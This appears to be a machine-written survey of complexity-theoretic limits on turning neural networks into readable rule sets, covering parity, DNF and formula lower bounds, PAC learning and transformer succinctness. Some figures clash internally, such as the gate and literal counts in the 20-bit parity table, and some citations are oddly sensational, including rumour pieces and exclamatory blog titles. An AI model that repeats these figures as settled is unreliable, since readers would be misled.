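# Complexity-theoretic limits on compressing neural network behaviour into human-readable rules

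## Networks, rules and the two questions about compression

A neural network computes its output through layers of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. Training, rather than a human designer, sets the numbers in those steps. To understand what a trained network does, someone may want to translate it into if-then rules, a flow chart or a logical formula that gives the same answers and that a person can read. Two branches of theoretical computer science are relevant to this task: complexity theory, which studies how much time a problem takes to solve or how long a description it needs, and computational learning theory, which studies what an algorithm can infer from examples. Their theorems apply to networks with discrete inputs and a yes/no output because such a network computes a Boolean function, which assigns 0 or 1 to every string of n bits.

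### A network as a Boolean function

Digital data are already bit strings. A grey-scale pixel with 256 levels takes eight bits, and a word from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes sixteen. A network with a yes/no output maps each input string to 0 or 1. A network with more than two possible answers is equivalent to several Boolean functions, one for each bit of the answer.

The correspondence is easiest to see when every neuron has a step activation, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of the neuron's inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. As *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) points out, each neuron is then a Boolean function, and the whole network is a Boolean circuit. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) describes a method that carries out this conversion for networks with hundreds of inputs. Most modern networks use other activations, commonly the ReLU, relu(t)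 = max(0, t), so their internal values are real numbers rather than bits, but their inputs and output can still be binary. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) treat a model as a function from {0,1}ⁿ to {0,1}. They put a step at the output of their ReLU networks because a trained classifier decides by the sign of its final score.

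Take the majority of three bits x, y and z, which is 1 when at least two of them are 1. Two ReLU units are enough:

h₁ = relu(x + y + z − 1), h₂ = relu(x + y + z − 2), output = h₁ − h₂.

With no ones or a single one, both units give 0. With two ones they give 1 and 0, and with three ones 2 and 1, so the difference is 1 in both cases. The same function has several readable forms (∧ is AND, ∨ is OR, ¬ is NOT):

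| Form | Majority of x, y, z | Size |
|---|---|---|
| DNF | (x∧y) ∨ (x∧z) ∨ (y∧z) | 3 terms, 6 literals |
| Decision tree | Ask x, then y. If they agree, answer with their shared value; if they differ, ask z and answer with z. | 6 leaves |
| Formula | (x∧y) ∨ (z∧(x∨y)) | 5 occurrences of variables |

A literal is a variable or its negation. A DNF is an OR of ANDs of literals, and each AND is called a term. A DNF therefore reads as a list of if-then rules: if x and y, yes; if x and z, yes; if y and z, yes; otherwise no. A decision tree is a flow chart that tests one input bit at a time and ends in an answer, and its size is its number of leaves. The formula has the fewest literals of the three, but it may not be the easiest to read.

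### The rule languages and what counts as faithful

The weakest language is the single conjunction, one AND of literals such as x∧¬z. Each variable can appear plain, appear negated or be absent, so n variables give only 3ⁿ conjunctions, and majority is not among them. Every richer language can express any Boolean function if its size is unlimited; a DNF can use one term for each accepted input. "More powerful" therefore means able to express more within a given size.

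A conjunction of k literals can be written as a decision tree with k + 1 leaves. Writing one term for each path that ends in a 1 turns a decision tree into a DNF, so the DNF never has more terms than the tree has leaves. (The tree for majority gives (x∧y) ∨ (x∧¬y∧z) ∨ (¬x∧y∧z), which is slightly clumsier than the DNF in the table but equally correct.) Apart from negations, a DNF has two layers, with ANDs below and one OR on top. Constant-depth circuits allow any fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates, each with any number of inputs. Formulas can have any depth, but an intermediate result has to be written out again each time it is used. A constant-depth circuit with s gates and inputs and d layers unfolds into a formula of size at most about s^d, which is polynomial in s for fixed d.

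General circuits, at the top, may reuse intermediate results, which can make them much smaller than formulas. Parity, for example, is the function that is 1 when an odd number of bits are 1. For two bits it is (a∧¬b) ∨ (¬a∧b), which uses each input twice. To compute the parity of sixteen bits, one can pair the bits, then pair the results, and so on. A formula built this way must write out each intermediate result twice, so it contains 256 occurrences of variables. A circuit computes each result once and uses 45 AND and OR gates.

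An explanation is exactly faithful if it agrees with the network on all 2ⁿ inputs. It is approximately faithful, with error ε, if it disagrees on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from a stated distribution. The error depends on the distribution. For example, the one-literal rule "answer x" matches the majority of three bits x, y and z on six of the eight inputs, so its error under the uniform distribution is 1/4. If y always equals x in the data, the same rule has no error, and testing it on that data would not reveal that it ignores y and z.

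### Every circuit is also a network

Translation also runs in the other direction, from logic to networks, and most of the hardness results for networks depend on it. Barceló and colleagues give the construction in full. For inputs that are 0 or 1:

- NOT x is relu(1 − x).
- x AND y is relu(x + y − 1), since the sum exceeds 1 only when both bits are 1. With n inputs the unit is relu(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)).
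- x OR y is NOT(NOT x AND NOT y), by De Morgan's law, which comes to relu(1 − relu(1 − x − y)).

A wire in a circuit may skip layers, but a connection in the network only joins one layer to the next, so the construction carries a value forward through units that compute relu(x), which leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. Connections that the circuit lacks get weight zero. A final unit, step(2x − 1), gives the yes/no output. The number of neurons is at most roughly the number of gates times the number of layers, if wires leaving the same gate share one chain of carrying units. The conversion takes polynomial time.

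Circuits can also simulate networks, because circuits of moderate size can add, multiply by fixed rational weights and compare with zero. So small networks and small circuits compute the same functions, up to polynomial factors in size.

One can convert any circuit into a ReLU network, so an algorithm that quickly answered a certain question about every ReLU network could also answer it for circuits. If the question is hard for circuits, no such algorithm exists. The hardness results that Barceló and colleagues prove for their queries do not depend on great depth, since they already hold for networks with a small, fixed number of layers. But the argument concerns an algorithm that must work on *every* network, including those wired by hand to encode a hard logical puzzle. Trained networks might be easier, and Barceló and colleagues list the focus on the worst case among the limitations of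 their framework.

### Hard and easy problems

"Hard" has a precise meaning here, which rests on a few classes of yes/no problems.

P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Evaluating a network on a given input is in P because it takes only one pass through the layers.

NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that are quick to check. A Sudoku, for example, can take a long time to solve but seconds to check (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*). One NP question about networks is whether a given network accepts at least one input, and any input it accepts is a proof. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also lies in NP. The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding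 whether some assignment satisfies an AND of clauses, each an OR of three literals (Computational Complexity, 2026, *The Exponential Time Refutation*).

A problem is in coNP if its no-answers have short proofs. Deciding whether two formulas are equivalent is one such problem, because a single input on which they differ proves that they are not equivalent. No comparably short proof is known for the case where they are. *Minimization for Generalized Boolean Formulas* (2011) relies on the fact that this problem is coNP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest in coNP. Checking that a rule set is exactly faithful to a network is a problem of the same kind, so even someone who already has a perfect explanation may have no quick way to confirm it. Approximate faithfulness is far easier to check. About 26,500 random inputs are enough to estimate the rate of disagreement to within one percentage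 point with 99% confidence, however many input bits the network has.

Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of the form "is there an x such that for all y a quick check succeeds?" The natural example is the search for a short explanation, which asks whether some formula with at most k occurrences of variables agrees with a given formula on all inputs. *Propositional formula minimization is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete under many-one reductions* (2026) proves that this problem is among the hardest in Σ₂ᵖ, in the strongest usual sense. Researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ is strictly harder than NP, because even after guessing the right short formula, one must still solve a coNP problem to check it.

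Reductions connect these classes. A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answers. Barceló and colleagues use one to show that it is NP-hard to decide whether flipping at most k input bits can change a network's decision. They start from Vertex Cover, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a graph has a set of at most k vertices that touches every edge. The reduction assigns a bit to each vertex, writes a clause (u∨v) for each edge, and converts the AND of these clauses into a ReLU network by the gate construction. The network rejects the all-zeros input, and flipping a set of bits to 1 makes it accept exactly when the corresponding vertices form a vertex cover. For a triangle, the formula is (x∨y)∧(y∨z)∧(x∨z), which is again the majority of three bits. Covering a triangle takes two vertices, so it takes two flips to turn 000 into an input with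 a majority of ones.

These hardness results all assume that P and NP differ, and nobody has published a proof that they do. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe they differ. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* on 24 November 2026 that he was 96% confident of it.

### Learning from examples

The classes above concern a network or formula that is given in full. Learning theory assumes only a supply of inputs labelled with the correct answers. Its standard model is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, defines it in terms of an unknown target function f from a known class, such as all conjunctions, and an unknown distribution D over inputs. The learner draws random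 inputs x from D with their labels f(x) and outputs a hypothesis h. For every f in the class and every D, the error of h must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where the error is the probability that h(x) ≠ f(x) for a new x from D. The ε allows for rare inputs missing from the sample, and the δ allows for an unrepresentative sample.

A simple algorithm learns conjunctions. It starts with the AND of all 2n literals and, for each accepted example, strikes out the literals that are false on it. With four variables, the accepted input 1100 removes ¬x₁, ¬x₂, x₃ and x₄. The literals of the true conjunction are never struck out, so the final hypothesis agrees with the whole sample.

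Why should agreement with the sample mean small error on new inputs? A hypothesis with error above ε agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). If the learner chooses among H hypotheses, the chance that any bad one survives is at most H·e^(−εm), and this drops to δ once

m = (1/ε)(ln H + ln(1/δ)).

For conjunctions of 20 variables, H is 3²⁰. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 532 examples, out of more than a million possible inputs.

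The elimination algorithm is a proper learner because its output has the same form as the target. An improper learner may output any predictor that is quick to evaluate. Servedio gives the example of learning a DNF with k terms. By the distributive law, (a∧b)∨(c∧d) equals (a∨c)∧(a∨d)∧(b∨c)∧(b∨d), and any k-term DNF similarly equals an AND of clauses with at most k literals each. The elimination algorithm can therefore learn the function in time n^O(k) by treating every possible clause as a new variable. The result works for prediction but can be a poor explanation, since three rules of ten conditions each may become a thousand clauses.

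A learner may also be allowed membership queries, in which it picks an input and receives the target's value there. Given one accepted input, it can identify a conjunction over n variables exactly with n queries. It flips each bit of that input separately, and the variables in the conjunction are those whose flips change the answer. Anyone who can run a network can make membership queries and generate unlimited labelled examples, so the interpreter of a network has an advantage over the learner in Valiant's basic model.

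### Existing and being findable

Two questions about compression are easy to confuse: whether a short, faithful rule set exists for a given network, and whether any algorithm can find it in a reasonable time.

The sample bound for PAC learning shows how different the answers to the two questions can be. There are at most 3⁶⁰ ways to write a three-term DNF over 20 variables, about 4 × 10²⁸. By the formula above, some 1,400 examples are enough to ensure, with 99% confidence, that any such DNF that fits the sample is right on 95% of new inputs. A small sample is therefore enough to identify a good rule, but checking the candidates one by one is infeasible, so finding the rule requires a faster search method. Servedio notes that polynomially many examples suffice to learn even the far richer class of all polynomial-size circuits, but that hypotheses that fit the examples "may be hard to come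 by".

The two answers also rest on different kinds of evidence. A counting or combinatorial argument can sometimes prove that a function has no short DNF, and that result would hold even if P = NP. Proving that no algorithm can efficiently find a short DNF when one exists normally requires assuming P ≠ NP or something stronger. More computing power can help with the search, but if no short DNF exists, the only options are to tolerate errors or to write the rules in a different language.

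Both questions are about size, which is a rough substitute for the readability that the person asking cares about. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own measure, which rates a type of model as more interpretable when questions about it are easier to compute. They offer it as a formal proxy for something that most definitions tie to human judgement. A rule with forty familiar conditions may be easier to follow than a formula with five literals and nested negations, and a two-line rule about individual pixels may tell a reader nothing. The choice of language can matter even more. "More than half of the eleven bits are 1" is one short sentence and a single step neuron, while the smallest DNF for it has 462 terms. If circuits count as explanations, every small network is already a short, perfectly faithful explanation of itself. Size is most informative when it is large.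 Nobody will read a rule set with a million terms, so a proof that a network needs that many rules out a readable explanation in that language, but a rule set of twenty terms may still be hard to understand.

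## Functions that small networks compute and short rule sets cannot

Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of input bits are 1, is the standard example of a function that a small network can compute but no readable list of if-then rules can express. The proof is short and doesn't rely on any unproved assumptions.

### Parity as a network and as a rule list

Take a network with n hidden units, each with a step activation. Unit k fires if at least k of the n inputs are on, which needs only input weights of 1 and a threshold of k. The output adds the hidden units with alternating signs:

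output = h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄ + …

If s inputs are on, units 1 to s fire and the others stay at 0. The sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − … with s terms, which is 1 for odd s and 0 for even s. For 20 inputs, the network has 20 hidden units and 440 weights and thresholds, and nearly all the weights are 1.

Extra layers make the network smaller still. Suppose s, the number of 1s in the input, lies between 0 and 32. Replacing s by |s − 16| does not change whether it is odd, and the new number lies between 0 and 16. Repeating the step with 8, 4 and 2 leaves a number t between 0 and 2. The output 1 − |t − 1| is 1 when t is 1, which means s is odd, and 0 otherwise. Each of the five absolute values takes two ReLU units, since |t| = relu(t) + relu(−t), so ten ReLU units in five layers compute the parity of up to 32 bits.

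A DNF for the same function needs exponentially many terms. Suppose one of its terms leaves out the variable xᵢ, and take an input that satisfies the term. Flipping xᵢ gives a second input that also satisfies it, so the DNF accepts both, although only one has an odd number of ones. Every term must therefore include all n variables, and such a term accepts exactly one input. Parity accepts half of the 2ⁿ inputs, so the DNF needs 2^(n−1) terms. For n = 20 that is 524,288 terms of 20 literals each, which would take six days to read at one term per second, while the network has 20 hidden units.

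The flipping argument also applies to decision trees. A path that does not test some bit gives the same output for both values of that bit, so every path must test all n bits, and the tree has 2ⁿ leaves. The same argument with 0 and 1 swapped shows that an AND of ORs needs 2^(n−1) clauses.

The short sentence "an odd number of bits are on" explains parity well, just as one short sentence explains majority. The proof rules out only short sets of if-then rules about individual bits, and adding "odd" to the rule language would give parity a short rule. This raises the question of whether a well-chosen vocabulary could do the same for every function.

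### Most functions have no short description

No language can describe every Boolean function much more briefly than its truth table, the complete list of its outputs. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs can have either output, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) Boolean functions of n bits. In any language, fewer than 2^b descriptions are shorter than b bits, and each describes at most one function. So fewer than one function in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than its truth table. With 20 input bits, the truth table has 1,048,576 one-bit entries, as many bits as about 130,000 characters of plain text.

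There are fewer than (16n)^s formulas with s occurrences of n variables, because each occurrence can be any of 2n literals, each gate can be AND or OR, and the gates can be nested in fewer than 4^s ways. For n = 20 and s = 125,000, this is less than 2^1,040,300, a tiny fraction of the 2^1,048,576 functions of 20 bits. Nearly all of these functions therefore need formulas with more than 125,000 variable occurrences.

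The counting argument also covers networks. A small network is a short description of the function it computes, so that function is not a typical one. The argument therefore implies little about a small network unless the network has stored arbitrary information. Suppose a coin toss decides the answer for each of a million chosen inputs. A step network can store the results with one hidden unit for each accepted input. There are 2^1,000,000 possible outcomes, so almost every such network has no exact explanation much shorter than a million bits. Unlike with parity, changing the vocabulary of the rules does not make the explanation much shorter.

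### Adding layers of AND and OR

Rules for parity are much shorter if they may have a third layer. For example, 100 bits can be split into ten blocks of ten. The whole string is odd when an odd number of blocks are odd, and a DNF over the ten block parities expresses this in 512 terms. Each literal in that DNF is a statement such as "block 3 is even", which can be written as an AND of 512 clauses that each exclude one unwanted pattern of the block. These ANDs merge with the AND of the term they belong to, so the result has three layers, an OR of ANDs of ORs. It uses 10,753 gates, while the two-layer DNF for 100 bits has 2⁹⁹ terms, about 6 × 10²⁹.

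With more levels of blocks, d layers of gates compute parity with size 2^O(n^(1/(d−1))), where O hides a constant factor in the exponent. Ignoring that constant, the exponent for 10,000 bits is 100 with three layers and 10 with five. Johan Håstad proved in the 1980s that this is essentially the best possible. His lower bound for parity is 2^Ω(n^(1/(d−1))), and it remains the best known for any explicit function at general depth d, according to Loff, Sherif and colleagues (2026), in *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove*. ("Explicit" means that someone can point to the function and compute it efficiently. The counting argument only shows that hard functions exist.)

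The switching lemma in that title is Håstad's main tool. It applies to a DNF whose terms have at most k literals, when each variable is left free with probability p and otherwise fixed by a coin flip. The probability that the remaining function needs a decision tree of depth t or more is at most (5pk)^t. If terms have at most ten literals and each variable stays free with probability 1/100, the chance of needing depth ten or more is below one in a thousand. Parity does not simplify in this way. If 100 of its 10,000 bits remain free, the remaining function is the parity of those 100 bits or its negation, which needs a decision tree of depth 100.

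To handle a deeper circuit, Håstad applies the lemma repeatedly. A shallow decision tree can be written either as an OR of short ANDs or as an AND of short ORs. So after each round of randomly fixing variables, the two bottom layers can swap places and merge with the layer above, which removes a layer from the circuit. A small circuit eventually becomes a decision tree too shallow to compute parity, which still depends on every variable that remains free.

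The collapse into a shallow tree also explains why small circuits of this kind cannot even approximate parity. On uniformly random inputs, a tree path that skips a bit is right exactly half the time, because flipping the skipped bit changes the correct answer but not the path. Only a path that asks about every bit does better, and it covers a single input. A tree with L leaves therefore agrees with parity on at most a fraction 1/2 + L/2^(n+1) of inputs. To be right on 75% of 20-bit inputs, it needs at least 524,288 leaves. For circuits with d layers and S gates, Håstad later proved that the agreement is at most

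1/2 + 2^(−Ω(n/(log S)^(d−1))).

For fixed d and S polynomial in n, the advantage over random guessing shrinks almost exponentially with n. Parity is an extreme case, and other functions, such as majority, have far shorter approximations.

The open-problem entry *Depth-3 circuits*, last verified in August 2026, gives n^(1/4)·2^√n as the exact growth rate of three-layer circuit size for parity. The best lower bound it lists for any explicit function is 2^(1.282√n), set in 2005 for a function that checks membership in an error-correcting code. Every method known until then gave an exponent at most proportional to √n. An unreleased OpenAI model has since got beyond that exponent, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the model's manuscripts as of 7 October, lists the result as "Beyond the square-root exponent for depth-three circuits". Leslie Valiant showed in 1977 that every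 linear-size circuit of logarithmic depth has a three-layer equivalent of size 2^O(n/log log n), so a function that needs larger three-layer circuits has no linear-size circuit of logarithmic depth.

### Formulas and the limits of what anyone has proved

If the rules may nest to any depth, parity no longer requires an exponentially large formula. The pairing formula for 16 bits contains 16² = 256 variable occurrences. This is the minimum, because V. M. Khrapchenko proved in 1971 that any formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs for the parity of n bits contains at least n² variable occurrences.

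His proof gives each function a score based on single-bit flips. For a set A of inputs that the function rejects and a set B of inputs that it accepts, E is the number of pairs, one input from each set, that differ in exactly one bit. The score is the maximum of E²/(|A|·|B|) over all choices of A and B. A single literal scores at most 1, since each input has only one flip that changes its value. When an OR joins two formulas, at least one of them accepts each input in B, so B and its pairs can be divided between them. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the combined formula's score is then at most the sum of the two scores. AND works the same way with A and B exchanged. A formula with m occurrences of literals therefore scores at most m. For parity, every flip changes the answer, so taking all inputs gives E = n·2^(n−1) and |A| = |B| = 2^(n−1), and the score is n².

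For the parity of 20 bits, the sizes come out as follows:

| Form | Size |
|---|---|
| Step network, one hidden layer | 20 hidden units |
| ReLU network, five hidden layers | 10 hidden units |
| Decision tree | 1,048,576 leaves |
| DNF | 524,288 terms, 10,485,760 literals |
| OR of ANDs of ORs, built from blocks | 97 gates, or 2,560 literals when written out as a formula |
| Formula, built by repeated halving | 448 literals (at least 400 are necessary) |
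| Circuit that reuses results | 57 AND and OR gates |

Khrapchenko's score never exceeds n², because no input has more than n neighbours. The best lower bound on formula size for any explicit function is roughly n³, and Loff and colleagues count the failure to beat it among the field's standing barriers. The bound comes from a function that Alexander Andreev devised in 1987. Half of its n input bits are the truth table of a function on about log n bits. The other half form about log n blocks, whose parities select the table entry to output. By the counting argument, some tables describe functions whose formulas need nearly n occurrences. With such a table in place, fixing all but a few bits of each block at random shrinks any formula by a factor of nearly n², yet what remains must still compute the hard function in the table. The original formula therefore had nearly n³ occurrences. A circuit,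 and hence a network, can compute Andreev's function with a number of gates proportional to n, since it only computes some parities and looks up an entry.

This cubic gap is the largest anyone has proved between small networks and formulas. It is enough to make an explanation unreadable at a few hundred inputs, but it is far smaller than the exponential gap for DNFs.

For general circuits the known bounds are much lower. Loff and colleagues put the record at about 5n gates. In November 2026 an OpenAI model proved the first bound above linear size, in a paper about matrix multiplication. The bound is for element distinctness, the task of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed the result while reading the published paper. The paper's computer-checked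 proof covered a special kind of network. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) supplied a computer-checked translation to ordinary circuits, where the bound is n(log n)^η gates, up to a constant factor, for some unspecified η > 0. OpenAI and Anthropic also proved VP ≠ VNP that month (Aaronson, 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*), but that theorem is about circuits that add and multiply numbers and has no direct bearing on Boolean formulas.

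### One forward pass has a polynomial-size formula

There is also a theorem in the opposite direction for transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. A forward pass is a single run of the model, from the text so far to a prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute the forward pass if the number of layers is fixed and the number of bits per internal value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. The class of functions that such circuits can compute is called TC⁰. A threshold gate is a neuron with a step activation, so the parity network above is a TC⁰ circuit.

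TC⁰ lies inside NC¹, the class of functions with polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth and two-input gates, because a threshold gate only adds and compares. A few gates can turn three binary numbers into two with the same sum by keeping the carries as a separate number. Repeating this reduces m numbers to two in a number of rounds proportional to log m, and one ordinary addition and one comparison then give the threshold gate's output. A circuit of depth c·log₂ n can be expanded into a formula with at most 2^(c·log₂ n) = n^c variable occurrences, because each layer at most doubles the size. Each output bit of one forward pass therefore has a formula of polynomial size.

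The polynomial bound can be too large to be useful in practice, because its exponent c grows in proportion to the number of layers. By Khrapchenko's argument, a formula for the majority of 9,999 bits needs at least 25 million variable occurrences. Substituting such formulas into one another through ten layers gives about 10⁷⁴ occurrences, and a large transformer has dozens of layers, each of which takes several layers of threshold gates. The shortest equivalent formula may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a shorter one. The theorem also describes a family of networks as the inputs get longer, so it sets no particular limit for a single model with a fixed maximum input length.

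Chain of thought removes even this guarantee. A model that writes out intermediate steps runs a new forward pass for every token, taking its earlier output as input, so the depth of the computation grows with the number of steps. In a 2024 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers with polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems in P. Nobody knows whether every problem in P has polynomial-size formulas. Most complexity theorists expect that some do not. If they are right, some small networks whose depth grows with the input have no polynomial-size formula either. But nobody has proved a superpolynomial lower bound of this kind, and it remains possible that every small network has a formula of, say, size n⁴.

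The natural-proofs barrier is one obstacle to such a proof. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich observed in the 1990s that the known lower-bound proofs contain an efficient test that distinguishes the truth tables of easy functions from random ones. Loff and colleagues explain that researchers believe TC⁰ contains functions that no efficient test can distinguish from random, and that if it does, then no proof of this type can show that a function lies outside TC⁰. Since TC⁰ functions all have polynomial-size formulas, such proofs then also cannot establish superpolynomial lower bounds for formulas. For circuits of AND and OR gates with at least seven layers, Loff and colleagues prove a version of the barrier without any assumption, which shows that arguments based on the switching lemma cannot establish bounds much larger than Håstad's.

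### How much shorter a transformer can be

All the comparisons so far let the input grow. One can also let the transformer grow and ask how large an equivalent description in another language must become. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, compare transformers with three other ways of specifying which strings to accept:

- Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes the positions in a string with words such as "since" and "until". A typical statement is that an a comes directly before every b.
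- A finite automaton is a flow chart that reads one symbol at a time and remembers only which state it is in.
- A recurrent neural network also reads one symbol at a time, and updates a fixed set of internal numbers.

Some families of languages (sets of accepted strings) have small transformers, but their smallest linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas and recurrent networks are exponentially larger, and their smallest automata are doubly exponentially larger. The gaps to LTL and automata cannot be wider, because every transformer in this model has an equivalent LTL formula of at most exponential size and an equivalent automaton of at most doubly exponential size. Converting an LTL formula to a transformer increases its size at most polynomially.

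The proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues uses transformers that count. In its simplest example, the transformer accepts only strings that list all the four-bit numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, each followed by a letter and a separator. At every separator, attention (the mechanism by which one position looks up information at another) finds the previous separator, and a small Boolean check confirms that the number has gone up by one. With N-bit numbers, the transformer grows only polynomially in N, but an accepted string has 2^N entries, or 12,288 symbols when N = 10. Any automaton that accepts at least one string accepts one shorter than its number of states, so an automaton for the N = 10 case needs more than 12,288 states.

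To get the larger gaps, Bergsträßer and colleagues stack such lists as the rows of a table. Attention also compares each entry with the one above it by finding the last occurrence of the same column number. The rows can then record each step of a machine that counts through every value of a 2ⁿ-bit number, so the shortest accepted string has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. An LTL formula that accepts anything accepts some string whose length is at most exponential in the formula's size, so the formula must be exponentially large. The argument about states shows that an automaton must be doubly exponentially large. A recurrent network with D internal numbers of k bits each has only 2^(kD) possible states, so the same argument shows only that it must be exponentially large.

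These hard examples are less of a problem for explaining real models. At n = 5, the shortest accepted string already has more than four billion symbols. The transformer rejects every shorter input, so the two-word rule "always reject" describes its behaviour on those inputs exactly. The doubly exponential gap therefore matters only if the explanation must cover inputs of unlimited length. The plain counter is more relevant to real models because its strings have realistic lengths, and recognising them already requires an automaton exponentially larger than the transformer.

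The theorems also concern a simplified transformer, in which each attention unit looks only at the position with the highest score. Real models use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over many positions, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the size comparison for those models open. Because of the simplification, no single transformer of this kind can compute parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones) for strings of every length. The hard cases all rely on large counters, and Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode them. They describe the evidence on whether training can produce such succinct transformers as mixed.

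## How far tolerated errors and richer languages shorten an explanation

An exact rule list for majority is almost as long as one for parity, but the list for majority can be much shorter if it may sometimes be wrong. How much shorter depends on which inputs it may get wrong.

### Majority with errors allowed

Take 21 bits, so that the answer is 1 when at least 11 of them are on, and consider an input with exactly 11 ones. A term that accepts it must contain all 11 of those variables. If one were missing, switching that bit off would leave an accepted input with only ten ones. No other input with exactly 11 ones satisfies the same term, so the DNF needs a separate term for each of the 352,716 ways to choose 11 bits out of 21. For n bits the number is about 0.8·2ⁿ/√n. Blais and Tan (2013), in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, credit this bound to Quine's work of 1954.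 They add that no monotone function needs a longer DNF. (In a monotone function, switching a bit on never changes the answer from 1 to 0.)

The obvious shortcut is an opinion poll: look at a few of the bits and answer with their majority. On uniformly random 21-bit inputs, polling gives the following errors:

| Bits polled | Terms in the DNF | Inputs answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 41.2% |
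| 3 | 3 | 36.6% |
| 11 | 462 | 23.5% |
| 15 | 6,435 | 17.1% |
| 21 | 352,716 | none |

To approximate majority with a fixed error by polling a subset of the bits, a DNF must poll a constant share of them, and the number of terms grows exponentially with the number polled. O'Donnell and Wimmer (2007) showed in *Approximation by DNF* that 2^O(√n) terms are enough for any constant error, which is optimal up to the constant in the exponent.

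*Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form* (Yang and Tan, 2020) gives the construction, which picks the terms at random. There are (ln 2)·2^w terms, each an AND of w = c√n randomly drawn variables. An input with equally many 0s and 1s satisfies any one term with probability 2^(−w), so it satisfies ln 2 ≈ 0.69 terms on average. The chance that it satisfies none, in which case the DNF outputs 0, is about e^(−ln 2) = 1/2.

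If an input has (n + t√n)/2 ones, where t usually lies between −2 and 2 for random inputs, the chance that it satisfies a given term is 2^(−w)·(1 + t/√n)^w, or roughly 2^(−w)·e^(ct). With c = 3, an input with t = 1 satisfies 14 terms on average, and one with t = −1 satisfies only 0.03. The DNF is therefore unreliable only when |t| is below about 1/c, and the share of such inputs is proportional to 1/c. For c = 3 and large n, the error averaged over all the random choices is about 12%, so at least one DNF has an error no higher than that.

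For 10,001 bits, the exact DNF has about 2^9,994 terms, a poll with 12% error still has about 2^8,640, and the random construction has about 2^300. The random construction is far smaller, but it still has too many rules for anyone to read, and the matching lower bound means that only the constant in the exponent can be improved.

The reduction in length also depends on allowing errors in both directions. Suppose each rule may fire only when the true answer is yes. Blais, Håstad and colleagues (2013), in *On DNF approximators for monotone Boolean functions*, show that a DNF made of such rules, with 10% error, still needs 2^(n−O(√n·log n)) terms for majority. Each term must contain more than n/2 variables without negation. Nearly all inputs have at most n/2 + O(√n) ones, so any of these inputs that satisfies the term has only O(√n) ones outside those variables. There are at most 2^O(√n·log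 n) ways to place them, so each term covers very few of these inputs. The short approximations of majority therefore consist largely of rules that sometimes fire when the true answer is no.

Other functions gain less from tolerated errors than majority does. O'Donnell and Wimmer also construct a monotone function that requires 2^Ω(n/log n) terms even with 1% error. Blais and Tan prove that, for any constant error, every function can be approximated by a DNF with O(2ⁿ/log n) terms. Their construction changes a few randomly chosen rejected inputs to accepted. Some small blocks of inputs then happen to be entirely accepted, and a single, slightly shorter term covers each block. At 1,000 bits this saves a factor of roughly ten, ignoring constants, on a list of about 2^1,000 terms. Almost no function allows a much larger saving, since nearly all still need Ω(2ⁿ/n) terms. Parity is an exception,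 since a DNF with 2^((1−2ε)n) terms approximates it with error ε.

### The choice of inputs

All of these figures assume uniformly random inputs, but real data are rarely uniform. The three-term rule that polls three of the 21 bits is wrong on 36.6% of inputs under the uniform distribution. If a coin toss instead decides whether each input leans towards ones or zeros, and each bit follows the lean with probability 0.9, the rule is wrong on only 2.8%. If every input has either 10 or 11 ones, the rule is wrong on 46.2%, hardly better than guessing.

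Can one ask for a short explanation whatever the distribution? Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study this for decision trees whose nodes apply tests from a fixed vocabulary, such as single features or straight cuts through the data. They measure a tree by its depth, the largest number of tests on any path. They assume that the vocabulary has finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit to how many points its tests can label in every possible way. Then there are exactly three possibilities for any target, and a disc in the plane can illustrate each of them:

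- Trees cannot approximate the target to arbitrary accuracy under every distribution. This happens if the tests only compare horizontal positions, because they cannot separate a point inside the disc from one directly above it.
- Trees can get as close as one likes under any distribution, but no function of the accuracy alone bounds their depth. This happens with cuts along arbitrary straight lines, since the data may crowd ever closer to the edge of the disc.
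- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every accuracy. This happens if no data fall in a thin ring around the disc, because a polygon drawn inside the ring separates the two sides perfectly.

There is no intermediate case, such as one where the depth has to grow slowly as the permitted error shrinks. To tell the last two cases apart, it is enough to know whether trees of some fixed depth can beat random guessing by a fixed margin under every distribution, which is a much weaker requirement.

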